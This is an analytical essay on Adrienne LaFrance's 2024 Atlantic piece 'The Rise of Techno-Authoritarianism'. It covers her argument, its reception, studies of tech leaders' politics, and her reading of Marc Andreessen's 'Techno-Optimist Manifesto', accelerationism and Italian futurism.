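# Adrienne LaFrance's "The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism": the essay, its argument and its critics

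## The essay, its author and its first readers

"The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism" is an essay by the American journalist Adrienne LaFrance, executive editor of *The Atlantic*, about the political beliefs of the people who run Silicon Valley's technology companies. It was online by 30 January 2024, when the news aggregator RealClearInvestigations picked it up. *The Atlantic* then printed it in the March 2024 issue as "The Despots of Silicon Valley". Some references wrongly give the January/February issue. LaFrance (2024) argues that these people share an antidemocratic ideology, that it has grown stronger as their companies have matured, and that they are now carrying it from social media into artificial intelligence.

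"Techno-authoritarianism" appears in the online headline but not in the printed text, where LaFrance writes of "authoritarian technocracy". Both terms mean the belief that those who build technology should shape society without its consent and without constraint. Technocracy is rule by technical experts instead of elected representatives, and authoritarianism is rule by a person or small group whom the governed can neither remove nor hold to account. LaFrance combines the two, arguing that unelected founders and investors set the rules of digital life and have come to believe that nobody should be able to stop them.

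Two events in late 2023 prompted the essay. On 16 October the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", about 5,000 words in praise of technology and markets as the source of human progress. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is the richest venture capital firm in Silicon Valley, with $90 billion in assets, according to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*. In November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, for the public good.

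### LaFrance's earlier writing

LaFrance had covered this subject for a decade. According to her author page at The Atlantic, she joined the magazine in early 2014 and was running its Technology Channel within the year. She became editor of the website in 2017 and executive editor in 2019. During those years she also introduced a series, listed on the Benton Institute's *Adrienne LaFrance* page, in which more than two dozen writers considered whether technology was hurting democracy and whether it could help save it. In October 2021 she reported on the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had taken from the company. Hendrix (2021), in *The Facebook Papers*, singled out her article from the many published that week. The article was about how much Facebook's own employees knew about the danger the company posed to American democracy.

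The 2024 essay grew out of two earlier ones about Facebook. *Facebook is a Doomsday Machine* (LaFrance, 2020), published on 15 December 2020, compared the company to a Cold War thought experiment, a device that destroys all human life when its sensors detect an attack, with no person able to intervene. LaFrance based the comparison on Facebook's design. The company had sought an audience of unprecedented size, which she called "megascale", and its algorithms favoured whatever made people react. "No one, not even Mark Zuckerberg, can control the product he made," she wrote.

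Gruber (2020), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, agreed with most of this but not with that sentence. In his view, Zuckerberg can adjust the algorithms that fill people's feeds and would like a less toxic site, but not if that made it less addictive. LaFrance's own evidence favours Gruber. LaFrance reported, citing *The New York Times*, that after the 2020 presidential election Zuckerberg had approved a change that moved accurate news sources up in the feed and buried highly partisan pages.

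By the following year, LaFrance was writing less about Facebook as a machine and more about who ruled it. In *The Largest Autocracy on Earth*, which *The Atlantic* printed in November 2021 under the headline "Facebookland", she described Facebook as a hostile foreign power whose head controlled about 58 percent of the voting shares. She treated the company's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed content decisions, as an imitation court, since Facebook hires and pays its members. She also placed Facebook's rise within "a larger autocratic movement" around the world. She mentioned Google and Amazon briefly, but her criticism focused on Facebook. She didn't extend it to a whole industry with its own creed until 2024.

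### The argument in order

LaFrance begins the essay with a chat log from 2004. Zuckerberg, then a Harvard student, offers a friend information about anyone at the university, says he has more than 4,000 emails, pictures and addresses that people simply submitted, and calls the people who trusted him "dumb fucks". LaFrance had quoted the exchange in 2020 to show the gap between what Facebook said about privacy and what it did. In 2024 she uses it to support a larger claim, presenting it as the first anecdote to choose for capturing Silicon Valley's dominant ideology. The 19-year-old's boast is weak support for that claim because, although it is good evidence of contempt for users, it is almost no evidence of a view about who should govern.

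LaFrance then recalls Zuckerberg's early motto, "Company over country", and a Christmas party in 2007 at which he told Sheryl Sandberg, later his chief operating officer, that he wanted every American with an internet connection to have a Facebook account. She attributes several harms to the company: a secret experiment on users' moods in 2012, a part in inciting genocide in Myanmar in 2017, and the use of the site to plan the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

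LaFrance then extends her argument from one company to the whole industry. She argues that anyone who means to make historic decisions for billions of people who did not elect them must first give up humility and nuance, and that many of the industry's leaders have done so repeatedly. The whole essay depends on this step, but she mostly asserts it. She gives YouTube, Instagram and Twitter a single sentence, in which she calls them as damaging as Facebook without offering an example, and Instagram belongs to Facebook's parent company anyway.

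LaFrance names the ideology only at this point. She grants that much of what these companies do is ordinary hypocrisy and greed, but holds that underneath lies "a clear and coherent ideology" that leads its holders to believe their power should have no limits. She sees the executives' talk of reason and freedom as cover. Their products impose their beliefs on people nobody consulted. She warns that Americans who worry about authoritarianism among Donald Trump's supporters risk overlooking a second illiberal force.

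LaFrance cites OpenAI as evidence that the habits of social media have carried over to AI. She sees Altman's return to the company as a victory of scale and profit over safety, though she concedes that he "may well be the right person for the job". She argues that behind the AI race is a belief that technology is inevitable and that whatever can be built must be built, and she quotes Altman and Zuckerberg to illustrate it.

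LaFrance then goes back a century to the first people to make technocracy a political programme, a small group of scientists and engineers in New York City. After the First World War, they wanted to replace representative democracy with a technological elite. They lost out to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, but she thinks their ideas lived on in the wider culture. She also discusses the Italian futurists, artists who glorified speed and machines, and the American poet Ezra Pound. Several futurist leaders became fascists, and Pound praised Mussolini and Hitler on the radio. LaFrance says this slide into fascism "wasn't inevitable", but she sees a pattern in which an aggrieved cultural movement that rejects the past can turn into a political one in a time of unrest.

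The history prepares the reader for Andreessen, who names the futurist leader F. T. Marinetti among his "patron saints". LaFrance writes that his manifesto is "not a fascist document, but it is an extremist one", a restrained judgment compared with the rest of the essay. She is also restrained about politics. To show the industry's rightward drift, she cites Trump's share of the vote in Silicon Valley, which rose from 20 percent in 2016 to 23 percent in 2020. The change is small and concerns the region's residents, few of whom run companies, and she does not rest her argument on it. The main dangers, she writes, "are not at this point political, at least not in the traditional sense". In early 2024 she was describing private control over the rules and customs of the digital world, which she thought could be as potent as political power, rather than an alliance between technology companies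 and a government.

LaFrance next quotes President Dwight Eisenhower's warning, in his 1961 farewell address, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". The quotation fits the older sense of technocracy better than hers, because Eisenhower feared that experts would capture the state, whereas the executives in her account hold most of their power outside it.

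### The change of mind on regulation

Late in the essay, LaFrance writes that for a long time she was closer to Andreessen's end of the spectrum on regulating technology, and resisted the idea that the social web needed regulation at all. The change in her views that she goes on to describe is smaller than a conversion from free markets to state control.

LaFrance used to doubt that governments could regulate the social web without doing harm themselves. Her earlier position also rested on the hope that the social web could still be a net good, and that with enough time the values that best served the public would win. She has given up that hope and now says that Silicon Valley's leaders "simply will not act in the public's best interest".

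LaFrance says she is still not convinced that a government can regulate the social web without doing harm. Her example is the "right to be forgotten," which lets people in the European Union ask search engines to remove certain results about them. LaFrance, a journalist, thinks such laws conflict with American protections for the press and endanger the public's right to know. She still much prefers competition to regulation.

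LaFrance wants regulation, with reservations, to protect children from the hazards of social media and to break up monopolies. Antitrust is consistent with her reservations, since it requires no official to judge what people may publish, and it promotes the competition she favours. Child protection is harder to reconcile with them, because a rule about what minors may see online is often a rule about speech. She does not say which rules she has in mind.

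LaFrance also thinks regulation will fall short, because she sees a problem in the technocrats' beliefs as well as in their companies' conduct. Laws can do little about "cultural rot", so she wants universities to lead in developing technology again and ordinary people to set their own norms for using it.

LaFrance dates the change only to "recent years", but her earlier essays show that most of it happened well before 2024. In December 2020 she already thought it too optimistic to expect "a bit of regulation" and a possible antitrust suit to fix a fault in the architecture of social networks. In 2021 she thought that regulators had good reason to go after Facebook, but that the country also needed "a civil-defense strategy". She therefore saw regulation of Facebook as necessary but not enough at least two years before she said the same of the industry. Her opinion of social media fell more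 slowly. In 2021 she still considered it, along with the internet and smartphones, "a net good for society", provided that platforms served the public. In 2024 she wrote of that belief in the past tense.

### Reception

The essay spread quickly, mostly through excerpts. RealClearInvestigations reproduced two of its paragraphs. On the first weekend of February it reached Slashdot, a long-running discussion site for programmers, where *The Atlantic Warns of a Rising 'Authoritarian Technocracy'* quoted it at length and drew 70 comments. Boucher (2024), a blogger, called it a "great piece" and quoted the passage that names the ideology. The futurist Gerd Leonhard quoted the closing paragraphs and added a gift link.

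On 8 February LaFrance was the guest on Radio Atlantic, the magazine's weekly podcast, in an episode that used the essay's online headline as its title. According to the episode description in The Atlantic's *The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism*, she explains the ideology of Silicon Valley's "unelected leaders" and calls the movement "techno-authoritarianism". Within about ten days, then, the headline's word had replaced the one in her text.

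The warmest institutional praise came from Pitt Cyber, the University of Pittsburgh's cyber institute, which called the essay "the best piece we've read" on how techno-authoritarianism governs the culture of Silicon Valley, in a reading list that seems to date from the same month. The AI ethics site of Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, hosts a copy of the printed pages, which is weak evidence that someone used the essay in teaching.

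None of these recommendations tests the argument. The objections came from forum readers, some of whom replied on Slashdot that anyone can close a browser tab, or that one elite was complaining about another. This early record contains no reaction of the kind that makes an essay a public controversy, such as a long published rebuttal or an answer from Andreessen, Altman or Zuckerberg. On the forum network Lemmy, a user called rockSlayer thought the article "pretty good" but the term "techno-authoritarian" "pretty meaningless", arguing that authoritarianism means only that some group has authority. The user preferred "techno-feudalism", for a world in which the owners of private capital act as the state.

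## What "authoritarian technocracy" means and whether the charge holds

### The definition and its premises

LaFrance describes authoritarian technocracy through a list of beliefs rather than a one-sentence definition. The new technocrats, she writes, "tend to" believe that technological progress of any kind is good in itself, that people should always build something simply because they can, that information should flow without friction regardless of its quality, that privacy is an archaic idea, and that people should welcome the day machines surpass human intelligence. "Above all," they believe "that their power should be unconstrained."

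Only that last belief is authoritarian. A programmer who neither has nor wants power could hold all the others. LaFrance also has the least direct evidence for the last belief, since she quotes nobody who states it outright. She infers it from what executives do and from Andreessen's hostility to any restraint on technology.

LaFrance's argument depends on four claims: the people who run technology companies hold these beliefs, the beliefs form one coherent ideology, the companies' products impose it on people whom nobody consulted, and power of this kind is authoritarian even without a government behind it. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, a company with no ideology beyond profit could still impose its products on the public, and ordinary regulation would then be the remedy. LaFrance needs the claim about ideology to support her further view that regulation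 will not be enough.

### Neighbouring terms

LaFrance takes the word "technocracy" from engineers whose aims were quite different from Silicon Valley's. Their leading figure, Howard Scott, formed the Technical Alliance in New York in 1919 and later led Technocracy Inc. He proposed to abolish money and prices. Engineers would run production across North America and give every adult an equal share of the output, measured in units of energy. The plan had no place for venture capitalists or founders with controlling stakes. The leaders LaFrance describes claim authority from ownership and market success, and Andreessen's manifesto names the credentialed expert as an enemy. On her account, they share with Scott the idea that people who can build things need no one's consent to reorganise society.

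State authoritarianism differs from LaFrance's authoritarian technocracy in its means, because a government can imprison people and a company cannot. Techno-feudalism is mainly an economic claim that platform owners live on what they can charge those who depend on them, much as lords lived on rents from land. Technofascism, a label that became common in 2025, means an alliance of technology companies with far-right state power, which LaFrance's term does not require.

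The label is clear enough to distinguish authoritarian power from ordinary authority, despite the complaint that it is too vague. An elected mayor has authority, but the office isn't authoritarian because voters can remove the mayor. Companies differ in how free they are from that kind of control, and LaFrance herself writes that a few people have authoritarian control "more or less".

### Facebook as evidence of imposition

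LaFrance relies mostly on Facebook to show that companies impose their systems on the public, and the mood experiment is her clearest case. For one week in January 2012, Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two colleagues from Cornell University changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the streams of friends' posts that Facebook selects for each user. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. It then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each time a user viewed the feed, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar proportion of posts hidden at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

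The effect was tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words in every ten thousand they wrote, and people who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference as a fraction of the normal spread between people, was 0.02 in both cases, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The experiment counted only words, so some users may have matched the tone around them without feeling any different.

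The experiment is therefore weak evidence of emotional control, but much better evidence about consent. Kramer and his colleagues treated every user's acceptance of the data policy on joining as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014), editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, expressed concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent or with letting people opt out. Facebook had broken no rule, because the federal standard for research on human subjects did not bind a private company. A firm could thus experiment on hundreds of thousands of people without asking them or needing outside approval.

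Myanmar is a far graver case, but LaFrance overstates Facebook's part in it. She writes of the company's "participation in inciting genocide" in 2017, when the army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2018 the United Nations mission that investigated the violence named the army as the main perpetrator and called for senior commanders to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and judged the company's response "slow and ineffective". But the mission did not determine how far Facebook posts had caused violence. It called for an independent examination of that question and regretted that the company could not provide data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

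Some of the stronger language about Facebook's role dates from March 2018, when the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told journalists that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's later written report is more careful and is the better guide. BSR, a nonprofit that works on business and human rights, found in its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), commissioned by Facebook, that a minority of users were trying to use the platform to incite offline violence. Facebook (2018) published the conclusion that it had not done enough before 2018 to prevent this, and agreed that it should do more.

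These findings support a charge of negligence more than one of incitement, but they still help LaFrance's case about imposition. Facebook, a California company, had become the main source of online information for a country whose people had no say in the platform's rules and no way to find out how hate spread on it. LaFrance also makes the larger claim that such systems "impose these beliefs" on the population. Facebook did impose a service, but neither case shows users coming to think that privacy is archaic or that machines ought to surpass humans.

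### What tech leaders believe

Three studies bear on whether the leaders share an ideology. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyses 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025 by seven executives and investors, including Altman, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina coded sentences that expressed this trust, contradicted it or responded to a worry about AI, then counted them per 1,000 words, giving the more forceful kinds double weight. Each text has one score for the doctrine and one against it. "Adherence" is the first score minus the second. "Balance" is the smaller score divided by the sum of the two, so it runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

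The scores varied so much that Pérez-Urbina rejects the idea of a monolithic elite. Andreessen's two texts were extreme in their faith and one-sidedness, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety policy leaned heavily the other way. Still, ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of near-utopia with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13 texts, the author acknowledged some risk and then explained it away or proposed more technology to deal with it; Andreessen acknowledged none in his manifesto. Five of the seven authors also moved towards the doctrine over time.

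This is useful evidence about rhetoric, but it only partly tests LaFrance's charge. Pérez-Urbina selected the authors who had written most, so the sample leaves out Musk and LaFrance's chief example, Zuckerberg. The scores may also reflect a text's audience as much as its author's convictions. And faith in technology is different from a wish for unchecked power, since a person can expect AI to cure diseases and still want a regulator to supervise it.

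Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, come closer to the question of power. In February 2017 they approached 4,245 founders and chief executives of technology companies, and 691 responded to their survey. Among respondents in the United States, 75 percent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9 percent had supported Trump. Large majorities favoured universal healthcare and higher taxes on the rich. Fewer than a quarter agreed with the libertarian idea that government should provide only defence and police. The respondents also scored very low on a standard scale of authoritarianism.

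The scale behind that score uses questions about which qualities matter more in a child, such as obedience or self-reliance, to detect intolerance towards people who break with convention. That is different from what LaFrance describes, so the score does not refute her. Someone can value independence in children and still think that no official should tell a founder what to do. On regulation, the entrepreneurs resembled Republican donors. Eighty-two percent of the entrepreneurs thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74 percent wanted labour unions to lose influence, and 70 percent opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis.

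The entrepreneurs disliked interference in markets as a matter of principle, not simply out of self-interest. Broockman and colleagues asked some respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Ninety-three percent approved of Uber's practice and 96 percent approved of the florists'. This dislike of interference is much milder than believing that one's own power should have no limits, but it is the part of LaFrance's central accusation that the survey supports. Most of the respondents were also far less powerful than her targets, and they answered years before the industry's best-known figures turned to Trump.

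The third study, *A class for itself* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021), covers people much closer to the ones she has in mind. Brockmann and colleagues asked everyone on a *Forbes* list of the 100 richest people in technology for an interview, but only one agreed, so they instead collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified English-language accounts. They compared these with the same number of tweets from random American users. The rich used words connected with merit in about twice as many tweets. Brockmann and colleagues also call the relationship of the rich with democracy contradictory, partly because words about democracy and words about money were slightly correlated in ordinary users' tweets (0.05) and hardly at all in the rich users' tweets (0.01).

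Both correlations are close to zero, and the word lists are crude. The list for merit includes "great", and the list for democracy includes "conference" and "convention", which executives may tweet about for reasons unrelated to voting. The study is more interesting on sincerity. LaFrance sees the language of progress and freedom as cover, but Brockmann and colleagues think most of these people do want to improve the world and fail to notice that their wealth lets them bypass the democratic process while doing so.

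LaFrance therefore claims too much with the word "coherent". There is good evidence of a shared dislike of regulation and a shared way of talking about progress, but little of a single creed. Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor who writes about the industry's ideas, argues more narrowly that a small class of billionaires radicalised, not the industry as a whole. What is known about employees fits that view. Hebrew University's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future* describes tech workers as liberal but divided, with non-developers such as support staff closer to other professional elites than to the developers they work with.

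### Whether private power can be authoritarian

One Slashdot reader said they could escape the technocracy by closing a browser tab, but a government would send people with guns. Another compared a platform's owner to someone who is free to decide which guests to invite into their home.

The difference is real, but the freedom to leave protects people less than these readers suppose. Users in the mood experiment had no reason to leave because they did not know about it. For most users in Myanmar, giving up Facebook would have meant giving up the internet. A Rohingya family could not protect itself by closing its account if its neighbours kept reading hatred on Facebook. LaFrance argues that people may also be unable to give up social media entirely or to refuse the surveillance software their employer installs.

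Another commenter called today's oligarchs "nothing special", since every generation believes that its own elite is uniquely dangerous. This is a fair reply to LaFrance's claim, which she does not try to prove, that Silicon Valley is reengineering society more profoundly than any centre of power since perhaps the New Deal. But it does not excuse the oligarchs' conduct. As someone answered in the same discussion, the telephone business was once a monopoly too, and the government broke it up.

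Readers also accused the press of defending its own influence. One pointed out that *The Atlantic* is itself backed by a technology fortune. The Emerson Collective, the organisation of Laurene Powell Jobs, widow of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, acquired a controlling interest in the magazine in 2017. The printed essay does not mention this, and it never names Apple. The magazine's ownership does not weaken LaFrance's argument, but disclosing it would have helped readers judge her choice of examples.

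The telephone case points to a limit on private power that LaFrance passes over quickly. A government can fine a company, split it up or forbid what it does. Executives are beyond control only as long as officials leave them alone, so their influence over officials matters a great deal.

In 1961 Eisenhower warned that experts might capture public policy, but he was not talking about private companies. Just before the lines LaFrance quotes, he spoke of the growing share of research that the federal government paid for or directed, and worried that federal money would come to dominate the nation's scholars. Brockmann and colleagues add that Eisenhower's support for education and research helped create the tech elite. His warning would apply to members of that elite who direct public policy, as some began to do within a year of LaFrance's essay.

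### The political turn

LaFrance's judgment that the main dangers were "not at this point political" was out of date by the summer of 2024. Musk endorsed Trump in July, and Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz followed within days. Musk spent more than $250 million on the election. He was neither elected nor confirmed by the Senate, but from January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, a new office that obtained access to federal agencies' records and pushed the agencies to dismiss staff and cancel contracts.

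As Pérez-Urbina recounts, the new administration also replaced President Biden's safety-focused order on AI with one about removing barriers to American leadership, and publicly backed a $500 billion investment project led by OpenAI. In the 2026 congressional elections, Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million, supported candidates opposed to strict state rules on AI. Much of its money came from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

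All of this is political in the most traditional sense. LaFrance was not wrong, because she qualified her claim with "at this point", but she did not see how close the change was. Her history of the Italian futurists, in which grievance turns a cultural movement into a political one, was a better guide to the next year than her description of the present.

Musk's time in government also shows the limits of a technologist's power. He left at the end of May 2025 and within days was quarrelling publicly with the president, and the administration carried on without him. He was unelected, but an elected president had given him his great power.

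Silicon Valley's voters moved toward Trump much less than its best-known billionaires did. LaFrance had noted a small rise in his vote there, and it continued in Santa Clara County, the heart of the region, where his share went from about 25 percent in 2020 to about 28 percent in 2024. Investors were divided. Vinod Khosla, whose 2024 text had one of the highest scores for faith in technology in Pérez-Urbina's sample, supported Kamala Harris. People with much the same faith in technology therefore ended up on opposite sides, which fits Daub's account better than LaFrance's.

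Andreessen explains his political shift as the end of a bargain. In a January 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, he said that founders had long been able to build companies, grow rich, give their money away and enjoy the respect of a Democratic Party they supported. He said Democrats then turned against business and technology, and that the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI companies finally drove him out. The 2017 survey lends this some support, since it found entrepreneurs who agreed with Democrats about almost everything except regulation. His account also helps LaFrance's case, because much of his grievance is that the government tried to constrain his industry.

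By 2026 other critics, including the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, had gone further than LaFrance, who stopped short of calling even Andreessen's manifesto fascist. Their term, "technofascism", brings in the state, which her definition left out, so it fits the events of 2025 better than her term does. It fits Musk's months in Washington most closely. It describes the industry as a whole poorly, because in 2026 tech companies were funding opposing sides of the argument over AI regulation, and several of their leaders were asking the government to limit their own work.

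## Andreessen's manifesto, accelerationism and Italian futurism

### What Andreessen argues

Andreessen (2023) makes a mostly economic case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He holds that everything good comes from growth, and that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going forever.

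Andreessen thinks markets should direct this technology. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can know what millions of people need and can make, whereas prices carry that information to buyers and sellers. A seller who ignores customers loses them, and Andreessen trusts this "market discipline" to prevent monopolies. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create and the rest goes to society. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". But the estimate is an average, so it cannot show that any particular product, such as a social network, did more good than harm.

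Andreessen's hopes for the future rest on intelligence and energy. He wants to put them "in a positive feedback loop, and drive them both to infinity". He does not explain the loop, but presumably cleverer people and machines would find cheaper energy, which would power more machines. He would raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand, starting with nuclear power. Goods would become as cheap as pencils, and the human population could pass 50 billion.

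Andreessen sees AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes and pandemics. So he argues that slowing it down would lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

Near the end, Andreessen lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include socialism, central planning, monopolies and the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean that nobody may use a new technology until someone has proved it harmless. He also describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "existential risk". He calls all this "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer was plainly right that the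 manifesto is political, since socialism and central planning are political ideas and so is opposition to them.

### Accelerationism and e/acc

Andreessen also says he believes in accelerationism, the view that people should deliberately speed up technological and economic change. Its best-known theorist is the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land described capitalism and technology as a single process that drives itself and would leave human beings behind, a prospect he welcomed. In 2012 he published "The Dark Enlightenment", an attack on democracy. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but rejects his prediction that humans will be left behind, writing, "All the machines work for us."

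Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible and opposes restraints on it. It began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry that AI could destroy humanity. The best-known account was Beff Jezos, a pun on the name of Amazon's founder. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that it belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

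Andreessen never writes "e/acc" in the manifesto, but he ends it with a list of 56 "patron saints", and the first two are Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another of the movement's founders. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, counted Andreessen among the effective accelerationists. Accelerationism also had more conventional defenders, such as Asparouhova (2024), whose *Tech Strikes Back* presented it as an overdue answer to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

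LaFrance names neither accelerationism nor e/acc. She quotes Andreessen's wish "to ensure the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever" but leaves out the sentence just before it, in which he announces his belief in accelerationism. She also does not mention Land, who would have supported her argument better than Marinetti does. Land attacks democracy openly, and Andreessen uses Land's concept to explain how progress works, whereas he takes only three sentences from Marinetti.

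The hosts of Chicago Booth's podcast *Capitalisn't* quoted the passage about the techno-capital machine when they asked whether Silicon Valley was turning fascist. They linked it to the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants to replace democracy with rule by a kind of chief executive. But Andreessen's borrowing of the phrase is weak evidence that he shares the politics behind it, particularly since he reversed its meaning.

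### Andreessen's defence

Andreessen defended the manifesto before LaFrance attacked it. He and Horowitz answered questions from readers, without mentioning Marinetti, in a podcast that their firm posted on 21 October 2023 as *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*. The firm reissued the episode on 1 January 2026 as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, with no reply to later critics.

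In the transcript from StationLM (2026), Andreessen begins by conceding that technologies are tools, which people have used for good and ill since the discovery of fire. He thinks the good has far outweighed the ill, so society should speed technology up and "deal with the issues as they arise". As a warning, he cites nuclear power, which he says America and most of Europe in effect banned out of fear, leaving themselves with coal and gas. Horowitz adds that some of the more thoughtful critics misread the manifesto as a call to let technology run wild.

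The two men also argued that regulation often protects big companies, because incumbents ask for safety rules that only they can afford to follow and sincere campaigners help them get those rules. LaFrance, who also prefers competition to regulation, would probably agree with some of this. But Andreessen's only remedy for monopoly is more competition, which does little where a company has already bought its rivals or where users stay because their friends do.

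Andreessen's evidence is sometimes weak. To show that markets help the poor most, he said that more people have smartphones and internet access than have electricity or running water at home. He was wrong about electricity. About nine in ten people had it in 2023, when only about two in three used the internet.

### How LaFrance reads the manifesto

LaFrance is right that the manifesto is not fascist, and Andreessen's full text contains more evidence for this than she mentions. He names authoritarianism among his enemies. He writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace", and that technology does not care about anybody's race, religion or gender. These lines weaken her claim that he represents an antidemocratic movement, but they don't refute it. The authoritarianism he has in mind is the state's, and he values democracies for their strength but never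 writes that voters should decide how a society uses technology. He also lists as an enemy "vetocracy", a word for political systems in which too many groups, often including courts, legislatures and local voters, can block a decision.

LaFrance overstates Andreessen's position on restraint. She writes that he concludes any attempt to restrain technology "under any circumstances is despicable", but he never writes anything so general. He welcomes the restraint that customers impose on sellers, and on the podcast he accepted that people must fix problems once they appear. He does not accept public rules made in advance. In the manifesto he mentions regulation only in the phrase "regulatory capture", which he counts among his enemies, and he approves of no law that limits a technology.

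On AI, LaFrance's description is nearly exact, because Andreessen objects to "any deceleration". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* goes slightly too far, since he uses the phrase for preventable deaths, not the regulation. He has not tried to soften the line, though. When Pethokoukis asked him to defend it in November 2023, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen answered that people notice the harm a technology does and overlook the harm its absence does. In his view, deaths that better medicine could have prevented are as serious as shootings.

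Andreessen has a point about unseen victims, but he counts only those who would die because AI was delayed. If AI can also kill, a delay that prevents a disaster saves lives, and by his reasoning a reckless release would be a form of murder too.

LaFrance writes that such a position "makes sense only as a religious conviction". Andreessen's style supports her. He writes "we believe" more than a hundred times, announces "the good news" and promises to help people captured by false ideas. Even Max Olson, who shared the Substack copy of the manifesto because it matched his beliefs, wondered whether the ideology was moving toward "religion status". But much of the content is ordinary free-market economics, with claims about wages and prices that evidence can support or refute. A reader could accept most of it without faith.

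The charge about civic duty is stronger. In the manifesto, Andreessen lists "social responsibility" among the names of the demoralization campaign, and if innovation is already philanthropy, a founder who builds and sells owes the public little else. He does recognise some duties. He quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the duty to fight for a better world, and he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. Earlier in 2023 he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that the industry has "a responsibility to explain ourselves", though that is a small duty.

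LaFrance then applies Andreessen's description of his enemies to Andreessen himself. He describes experts who are "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable" and who play God with other people's lives. She quotes him exactly, except that she omits the opening words "the ivory tower", which show that he meant academics. The description fits him in important respects. Andreessen is unelected, and he joined Facebook's board in 2008, four years before the company's secret experiment on users' moods. An investor loses money when a product fails to sell but may lose nothing when it sells well and does harm. According to The Conversation, he once described his approach as "funding imperial, will-to-power people".

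Andreessen makes the same complaint about regulators. He told Pethokoukis that officials were holding up SpaceX's Starship rocket to protect some bird and that nobody had voted for that trade-off. But such officials apply laws that elected legislators passed and can repeal, while the public has no comparable control over a company's board.

On the podcast, Andreessen came close to accepting LaFrance's principle. He recalled that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had gone to President Truman with moral doubts about the atomic bomb, and that Truman wanted him out of the room. Andreessen sided with Truman, arguing that the decision belonged to the elected president, not the inventor. In the StationLM transcript, he said technologists should be humble and wary of "societal engineering". He was criticizing AI researchers who warn of danger, and he did not apply the rule to people who build and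 sell AI. Applied to both groups, it would allow an elected government to slow AI down.

### Marinetti and the road to fascism

Andreessen introduces his Marinetti passage as a paraphrase of "a manifesto of a different time and place" and does not name the author until the list of patron saints. Global Nerdy (2023), a blog, identified the source within two days and printed the original in translation. Marinetti wanted people to think of poetry as "a violent assault upon the forces of the unknown" that would make those forces bow to humanity. Andreessen replaces poetry with technology: "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". LaFrance reports this substitution accurately. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) notes that the two sentences before it, on beauty as struggle and on the aggressive character of masterpieces, come directly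 from the same point of the 1909 manifesto.

The new word changes the meaning, because Marinetti was telling poets to be aggressive, while Andreessen seems to mean that technology should conquer nature. He soon adds that "the lightning works for us". He also left out the worst of the original. Two points later, Marinetti glorifies war as the world's only hygiene and proclaims contempt for women. Andreessen, by contrast, praises markets for drawing people who might otherwise "raise armies" into peaceful work. On the podcast, he was unsure about great state projects like the atomic bomb project, because they might require a more militarised society.

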